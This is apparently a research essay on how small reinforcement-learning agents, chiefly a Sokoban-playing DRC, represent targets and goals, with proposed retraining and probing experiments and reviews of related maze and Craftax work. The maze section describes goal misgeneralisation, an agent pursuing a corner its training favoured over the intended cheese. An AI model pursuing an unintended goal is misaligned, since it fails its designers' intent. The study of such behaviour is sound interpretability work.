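This is slightly higher than the reported score, although the probe has no information about which target comes next. If all four targets were empty the whole time, the same probe would score 0.40. The researchers report no such baseline, so their result is weak evidence that the network singles out its next target.

The edits had little effect on the agent. The best-case figure adds no evidence beyond the average if it again counts a success in any of three attempts, because independent attempts that each worked 4.6% of the time would also give 13.2%.

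The most likely explanation is that the network doesn't store the choice of target as a separate fact. The arrows from a box already lead to a particular target, so marking another square as the next target would leave the old route in place. But these edits can't rule out a separate representation. A probe that predicts something poorly also gives a poor direction for changing it, and the network receives the real board again at every tick, which could counteract an edit. The same team had much more success changing the agent's path by editing individual channels than by using a probe, but they don't report a similar test for the next target.

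### Location, anchor and value

Saying that the network represents a target could mean any of these:

- **Location:** its state shows which squares are targets.
- **Anchor:** it uses those squares to start, direct and stop routes.
- **Value:** it represents a box on a target as better than a box elsewhere, and uses this to choose between outcomes.

There is very strong evidence that the network represents where the targets are, since a single channel marks them almost perfectly. But this is little evidence about the network's goals or plans. Every layer receives the encoded board at every tick, so a network trained for a different purpose could also represent the target locations.

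There is good evidence that targets anchor the network's routes, since routes start beside them, grow backwards from them and stop at them. Most of this evidence comes from inspecting the weights and observing the network as it runs. No one seems to have moved a target in the network's internal representation, while leaving the image of the board unchanged, to test whether the route follows. This would require editing the encoder's output as well as the target channels, because the encoder would otherwise keep restoring the target's original location.

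The evidence that the network represents targets as valuable is much weaker. The channel that separates empty from filled targets gives unplaced boxes the same sign as empty targets, so it is simpler to read it as marking what the agent still has to deal with than as tracking success. The critic's estimate reflects the reward for placing boxes, but it can be predicted from the amount of planned walking, and the network does not use the critic's output to build its routes. Path activations help the network choose between routes, but they do not account for the step penalty and can favour a plan with a lower return.

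The value of targets may instead be built into the weights. The network was rewarded during training for pushing boxes onto targets, so gradient descent strengthened the weights that led it to do so. The trained network can then treat targets as the ends of routes without any activation that represents how good it is to reach them. On ordinary levels, it would behave the same way as a network that had such an activation.

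These possibilities are hard to separate in Boxoban levels because every target is worth the same. A signal for "this is a target" would be active on the same squares as a signal for "a box here earns a point", so a probe could not tell them apart. Researchers could separate them by training a new DRC on levels with more targets than boxes, where a box on a target of one colour earns one point and a box on a target of another earns three. If the network represented value, some signal should track the number of points across both colours and affect which target a box goes to. A network that used targets only as anchors might still learn to favour one colour, but through separate weights for each colour, without a common measure of what a target is worth.

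## What a changed reward would do to the representation of targets

Researchers could also test whether a DRC represents the value of targets by changing the reward of one that already puts boxes on them. If the network represents the targets' locations neutrally, further training could put that representation to a new use, but if it has only learned weights that lead boxes to targets, those weights will have to change.

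None of the main papers on the Sokoban DRC reports changing the reward and testing how the agent's representation of targets changes, though somebody may have tried it elsewhere. Researchers know enough about the circuit to make some predictions, and there are related experiments on three other small agents.

### Changing the reward without further training

A new reward has no effect on how a DRC plays if its weights stay the same. Guez and colleagues define the policy as a function of the observations so far,

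$$\pi_t = \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x_0, \dots, x_t),$$

and the reward is not one of those observations. Some recurrent agents do receive their latest reward as an extra input, so training can teach them to behave differently when their rewards change.

Suppose one box remains and the agent will finish the level in five steps. Under the original reward, the discounted return is about 9.3. Reversing the sign of the box rewards and the completion bonus changes it to −10.2. A critic that was accurate before the change would still predict 9.3 afterwards. The agent would still finish this level and play the next one in the same way.

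New rules can change a frozen network's behavior if they change its inputs. During training, a level always ended when the last box reached its target, so the network never chose a move on a solved board. If the level now continued, the agent might do almost anything, but only because the board would be unfamiliar.

### Devaluation in animals

Psychologists have a similar test for animals, called outcome devaluation. In *Retrospective Revaluation in Sequential Decision Making*, Gershman, Markman and Otto describe a 1982 study by Adams in which rats learned to press a lever for sucrose. Adams then paired the sucrose with illness, away from the lever. When the rats could press the lever again, without getting any sucrose, they stopped, although pressing had never been followed by illness. Rats with much more lever training kept pressing.

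Gershman and colleagues attribute the difference to two kinds of learning. A model-free learner stores a value for each action and changes it only when the action itself leads to a new result. A model-based learner works out what an action leads to and how much that outcome is worth, so it can lower the value of pressing the lever as soon as sucrose becomes unpleasant. Their own experiments on people fit a combination of the two, in which a model-based system replays past experience to update the stored values.

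The DRC doesn't match either type. It plans a new route for every board, so it is far more flexible than a table of cached values. But with its weights frozen, it would keep pursuing an outcome that had lost its value, as the rats with extra training did.

A closer equivalent of Adams's study would train the DRC briefly on levels where a box is one push away from a target, and penalize that push. Researchers would then freeze the weights and test the agent on levels where the boxes start further away. If the agent no longer brought distant boxes to targets, the change would have spread beyond the situations it was retrained on.

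In rats, this kind of spread suggests that the animal has a model of what the lever leads to. In a DRC, it could have a simpler cause. The network builds routes backwards from targets and applies the same kernels everywhere on the board. If the brief training weakened the kernels that start those routes, it would also affect distant boxes, even if the network had never represented the value of a target.

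### The first updates after a change

Further training compares each return with the critic's estimate. In the five-step example, the difference is −10.2 − 9.3 = −19.5 at the first move and even further from zero at the last. At first, the updates would make all five moves less likely, including harmless steps towards the box. Once the critic had learned to expect the new returns, training would mainly discourage the moves that made things worse.

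This early phase could damage parts of the planner that are still useful under the new reward. Researchers could reduce the risk by first training only the final weights that compute the critic's estimates, then letting the rest of the network change once those estimates were accurate. Otherwise, they might wrongly conclude that the network's planning depended on the old reward, when the abrupt change had disrupted it.

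### Which parts of the circuit would have to change

The effects of retraining should depend on what the new reward requires. These predictions are inferences from the reward and the known circuit, and they have not been tested:

| Change | Target detection | Kernels that start routes | Extension kernels | Selection between routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target rewards removed, levels still end when solved | little reason to change | little reason | little reason | little reason |
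| Target rewards reversed | useful only if boxes have to move | strong reason | may lose their use | some reason |
| Another object rewarded | must include the new object | strong reason | little reason | little reason |
| Step penalty altered | little reason | little reason | little reason | some reason |

Removing the reward for targets might not give the agent a new goal. Suppose researchers remove the rewards for boxes and completion but keep the step penalty of 0.1, and levels still end when every target has a box. An agent that solves a level in 30 steps loses 3 points, while one that never solves it loses 12. After discounting, solving the level is still better by 1.25 points, compared with 5.38 under the original reward, leaving out the rewards for individual boxes. The agent would have less reason to solve levels, but it would still need the targets and the whole planning circuit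 to do so.

Removing that reason would require every level to last for the same number of steps. All moves would then be equally good, and once the critic had learned the new returns, the main policy update would average to zero. Guez and colleagues also used an entropy bonus, which favours less predictable moves, and a penalty on large move scores. These would push the agent towards moving at random, but they could do this mainly by changing the output layers, while the recurrent layers continued to plan routes that the agent no longer followed.

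Under a reversed reward, the agent can do well on ordinary levels without using its record of targets, although the reversal seems to require the network to use that record in the opposite way. Solving a level in 30 steps would score −4 − 10 − 3 = −17 points, while leaving the boxes alone and walking around for 120 steps would score −12. Discounting doesn't change which is better. The agent could learn to avoid pushing boxes, and its target detectors and extension kernels would then be of little use.

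Researchers could instead start each level with the boxes on targets and reward the agent for pushing them off. The agent would still need to know where the targets were, but any free floor square would do as a destination, so most routes would be one square long. The kernels that start routes would have to stop routing boxes towards targets, and the extension kernels might weaken because long routes would no longer be useful. A decline in planning would therefore not show that planning had depended on the value of targets.

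Rewarding a different object is a better test because the agent would still need long routes. Suppose each level also has four blue squares, and only boxes on blue squares earn points. Pushes would still move boxes the same way, so the extension kernels and the competition between routes could stay largely unchanged. Training would mainly have to make routes start at blue squares instead of the old targets. The network would not need to erase its record of the old targets, as long as that record no longer led the agent to push boxes there.

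How easily a network learned the new reward could depend on the colour of the new squares. The encoder in Taufeeque and colleagues' network has no nonlinear step, so a colour halfway between those of plain floor and a target produces an encoding halfway between their encodings. Such a square might already start weak routes before any retraining. Bush and colleagues' network receives a separate symbol for each kind of square, so a new object would need an eighth input with untrained weights. If the two networks learned the new reward at different speeds, the difference could come from their inputs.

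All colour information in the first network enters through a convolution with 4 × 4 × 3 × 32 + 32 = 1,568 parameters, about 0.12% of the total. A small change there could have a large effect on where routes begin. It would also affect how the network represents other objects, because all colours share the same three input values. Other weights would probably have to adjust as a result.

**Altering the step penalty.** This should have the least effect on targets. Suppose the agent can make the final push now, for a total of 11 points before the step penalty p, or waste one step first. With the usual discount, waiting costs

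$$0.33 + 0.97p.$$

Finishing one step later loses the agent about 0.43 points with a step penalty of 0.1, and 0.33 with no penalty. Discounting therefore accounts for about three quarters of the incentive to finish quickly when the penalty applies. The agent would gain from delaying only if it earned more than about 0.34 points per step, which would give it a reason not to finish.

Smaller changes would mostly affect the critic, the agent's habit of pacing, and choices between plans with different amounts of walking. The path channels do not record a plan's length, so there is no value for the length of a route that training could simply turn up or down. A stronger preference for short plans would have to come from changes in how routes compete or in the unexplained channels that influence them. (The agents trained with a cheaper waiting action are not an example of this, because they had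 that action from the start.)

### Retraining an agent in Craftax

In 2025, a researcher tried to change the goals of an agent trained to play Craftax, a two-dimensional game inspired by Minecraft. In the game, the agent gathers materials, makes tools, fights monsters and earns rewards for completing a series of achievements. The agent was a transformer with about 5 million parameters, trained by model-free reinforcement learning for a billion steps.

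The researcher had considered the Sokoban work but thought the environment made it infeasible to give the DRC a new goal. Ordinary Boxoban levels have only one kind of target for boxes, but adding a second kind would solve this. Craftax already has many tasks that use the same skills.

In the first experiment, the researcher trained linear probes to predict the agent's next achievement, the next item it would gather, the next item it would craft and the next square it would interact with. The probes were accurate, but so were baseline probes on the raw observation, because the agent's surroundings and inventory often make its next task obvious. Adding the probes' vectors to the activations did not make the agent pursue other goals.

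The researcher concluded that the agent does not seem to represent explicit goals. The probe results alone are weak evidence for this, because a network could represent a goal that is also easy to predict from the observation. The failed edits add some support, though edits made through probes can fail for other reasons.

In the second experiment, the researcher changed the reward. Copies of the agent received 50 million more steps of training, each with a reward for only one task. There were twelve tasks:

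- hunting cows, snails, zombies or skeletons;
- making torches or arrows;
- gathering coal, iron, stone or wood;
- placing stone on water or lava.

A penalty during retraining discouraged large changes to the weights. The researcher then copied only the weights that had changed most into the original agent and measured its return over 1,000 episodes. Copying between 500 and 50,000 weights, or 0.01% to 1% of the total, was enough for the original agent to match the retrained one on the new task.

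The number of changed weights is small partly because the penalty favored changing as little as possible during training. The result shows that changing a few weights is enough to redirect the agent, but not that the original agent stored its goals in those weights.

When the researcher repeated the training with five random seeds, many of the same weights changed the most each time. The write-up compares this overlap with the overlap expected by chance, which is almost none. A comparison with other tasks is more useful, because some weights may change a lot under any new reward. As one would expect of similar tasks, hunting zombies and hunting skeletons changed many of the same weights. Copying the weights for two tasks together usually made the agent pursue both.

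The researcher interpreted the results as showing that the agent has reflexes tied to particular goals, and that these can be partly redirected. There was no sign of long-range reasoning that could be directed toward an arbitrary new goal. Ten of the twelve tasks already earned a reward the first time the agent completed them in the ordinary game, and the other two helped it get around. Retraining may therefore have strengthened habits the agent already had.

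The Craftax result does not transfer directly to the DRC, which builds routes many moves long. If a small weight change made those routes lead to a new object, it would redirect a planning process, whereas the change in Craftax may only have strengthened existing reflexes.

### Switching between two keys

Another researcher trained a small agent to pursue two goals in turn. It moved around a 4×4 grid containing a blue key, a purple key, a key of another colour and a moving obstacle. During the blue phases, the blue key earned nearly one point and any other key earned 0.1. During the purple phases, the purple key earned the higher reward. The agent lost a point if it hit the obstacle.

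Each phase lasted 15 rounds of training. In each round, 32 copies of the game ran for 512 steps each, which comes to about 246,000 steps per phase. The agent's input did not show which reward was in force, so, as expected, its returns were low after a switch until training had changed its weights.

By the end of most later phases, the agent earned between 0.9 and 0.95 on the current goal. At first, it had needed more than one phase to reach 0.9 on either goal, so it kept some of what it had learned after each switch. The results were similar across ten random seeds, although some agents temporarily got worse after learning both goals.

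The researcher suspected that the network had a separate representation of its goal and hoped to edit that representation so that the agent would collect a key of a third colour. A less ambitious plan was to transplant the goal from a blue-key agent into a purple-key agent. The write-up covers only the training, so it does not show that either edit would work.

The agent may also have relearned quickly because it could still avoid the obstacle, recognise keys and walk to them, and only had to change which of two colours it preferred. Repeated switching may have moved its weights to a point from which both goals were easy to learn. A DRC trained on one reward for two billion steps has not been through this switching.

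### Steering a maze agent without retraining

An earlier experiment changed where an agent went without changing its weights or its reward. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied a network with 3.5 million parameters that other researchers had trained to find cheese in a maze. During training, the cheese was always in the top-right 5×5 area. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes went towards the top-right corner.

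This is an example of goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent competently pursues something its designers did not intend. The agent's choice was partly predictable from three distances between the cheese, the corner and the square where the two paths split. A simple classifier using these distances was 82.4% accurate at predicting whether the agent would reach the cheese, compared with 71.4% for always answering yes.

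About halfway through the network, Mini and colleagues found 11 channels, out of 128, that tracked the location of the cheese. They tested these channels by replacing their activations with activations from another maze. This changed the agent's most likely move where the paths split in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the second maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect behaviour mainly through the location of the cheese, though they also carry some other information.

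The researchers then set one activation in one of these channels to a high value. The agent often ignored the real cheese and went to the matching part of the maze, though this did not work for every location. On 13×13 mazes, a score for how readily the agent went to the chosen square averaged 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. Moving the real cheese worked better than either edit, so the network must have other ways of tracking it.

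They also subtracted the difference between the network's activations with and without cheese. This made the agent much less likely to go to the cheese, but adding the same difference did not make it more likely. The subtraction often had the same effect as hiding the cheese from the network. The edit therefore seems to change whether the network detects cheese, and there is little reason to think it changes how much the cheese is worth.

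The replacement test is the useful part of this work for the DRC. It distinguishes a record of an object's location from one that guides behaviour, and it could be repeated before and after a reward change. If the test still succeeded after the change, that would show that the network still used targets as anchors, but not whether it represented their value.

### Retraining the Sokoban network

Taufeeque and colleagues published their trained DRC and their code, so researchers could test this directly. A good experiment would be to retrain the network on levels with four blue squares added and the old targets kept in place. Boxes on blue squares would earn the rewards that boxes on targets used to earn, boxes on the old targets would earn nothing, and the level would end when every blue square had a box. The researchers would save copies of the network throughout retraining.

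They would apply to each copy both the old probe, with its weights fixed as learned on the original network, and a new probe trained on that copy's activations.

| Old probe | New probe | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| succeeds | succeeds | the information remains in the same form |
| fails | succeeds | the information remains in a different form |
| fails | fails | the information is gone, or a linear probe can't read it |

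Box-direction labels normally come from what the agent goes on to do, so after retraining they would describe routes to the blue squares. To look for the old plan, researchers would need labels based on the pushes the original agent would have made. They could get these by giving the original agent the same boards, with the blue squares replaced by plain floor, and letting it play on.

Researchers would then test the probes only on squares where the original and retrained agents' pushes differ. If a probe could still predict the original agent's pushes there, the retrained network would probably still be computing routes to the old targets, even though the agent no longer followed them.

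The researchers would also repeat the earlier edits. If the old vector for a push to the right still made the agent push boxes to the right, the network would still be storing its plan in the same way after the change of destination.

Copying weights, as in the Craftax experiment, could locate the change more precisely. Researchers could separately put the retrained encoder (17,984 parameters, about 1.4% of the DRC's total), recurrent layers (35%) and output layers (64%) into the original network. If the new encoder alone made the original agent take boxes to the blue squares, the planner would have stayed the same while the ends of its routes changed. If the retrained parts produced the new behaviour only together, it would depend on changes throughout the network.

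Researchers should do all of this on several networks, such as the five that Taufeeque and colleagues trained, because a single network might change in an unusual way.

### Targets are visible in the picture

If a probe could still find the old targets after retraining, that would prove very little, because the targets are visible in the input. In Bush and colleagues' version of the game, each kind of square has its own symbol, so a linear probe could find every target from the raw observation alone. A probe could probably locate the targets even from the activations of an untrained DRC.

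Bush and colleagues compared their probes for future pushes with a baseline probe on the raw observation. That baseline would not help with targets, because both probes could score close to 100%. A better comparison would include an untrained DRC and one trained from the start on the blue squares, which was never rewarded for the old targets. If the old targets were equally easy to decode in all three networks, the result would not show what the retrained network had kept from its original training.

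Editing the network's activations would be more informative. As in the maze experiment, researchers could replace the activations of channels that mark targets with those from a board that differs only in the location of one target. As a control, they would use activations from a different board with targets in the same places as the original. If the agent's routes followed the false target before retraining but not afterwards, the network might still record where the old targets were without using that information.

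Because the encoder keeps restoring the target's real location, researchers would have to repeat the edit at every tick. Changing the encoder's output everywhere would amount to showing the network a different board. Researchers could instead send the altered output only to the channels that mark targets in one test, and only to the path channels in another. Comparing the two would show whether the network starts a route at a target using the encoder's output directly or using its separate record of the target.

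### Relearning the old reward

The agent can also retain what it learned under the original reward in a form that probes miss. To test for this, researchers could restore the original reward after the agent has learned the new one, and measure how quickly it relearns the old way of solving levels. They could compare its speed with that of a network trained from scratch on the original reward.

Comparing the retrained network only with a new one would overstate the effect of the original training, because any agent that can push boxes to blue squares has already learned a lot about Sokoban. The necessary control is a second network trained from scratch on the blue squares and then switched to the old targets. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new network needs 100 million steps to learn the old targets, the control needs 40 million and the retrained network needs 10 million. General skill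 at Sokoban would then account for 60 million of the 90 million steps saved, and the original training would account for the other 30 million.

The learning rate would have to be the same in each comparison. Guez and colleagues lowered theirs from 0.0004 to zero over 1.5 billion steps, so anyone retraining a finished network has to raise it again. A high rate could erase old structure that a lower one would have preserved, so the comparisons should be repeated at more than one rate.

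Relearning speed doesn't show which part of the network survived, so researchers would also need to track the weights. Taufeeque and colleagues tracked the weights of the kernels that make directions compete during the original training. These weights were close to zero for the first 10 million steps. By 19 million steps, less than 1% of the full run, each direction supported itself and suppressed the others. The pattern then stayed the same while the weights grew.

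They summarised it with a score computed from the average weight S that connects a direction to itself and the average weight C between different directions:

$$\frac{S - C}{|S| + |C|}$$

This score is 1 whenever S is positive and C is negative, however small both are. At the end of training, S was about 0.5 and C was about −0.2. If retraining shrank both weights by 90%, the score would still be 1, although the competition between routes might no longer work. Researchers should therefore track the two weights separately.

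Mini PacMan would be a useful second test. Guez and colleagues mention a version of the game with five reward structures, and Bush and colleagues have found preliminary signs of planning in a DRC that plays Mini PacMan. Researchers could retrain that agent on a different reward structure without adding new objects, so unfamiliar colours or symbols could not explain the result.
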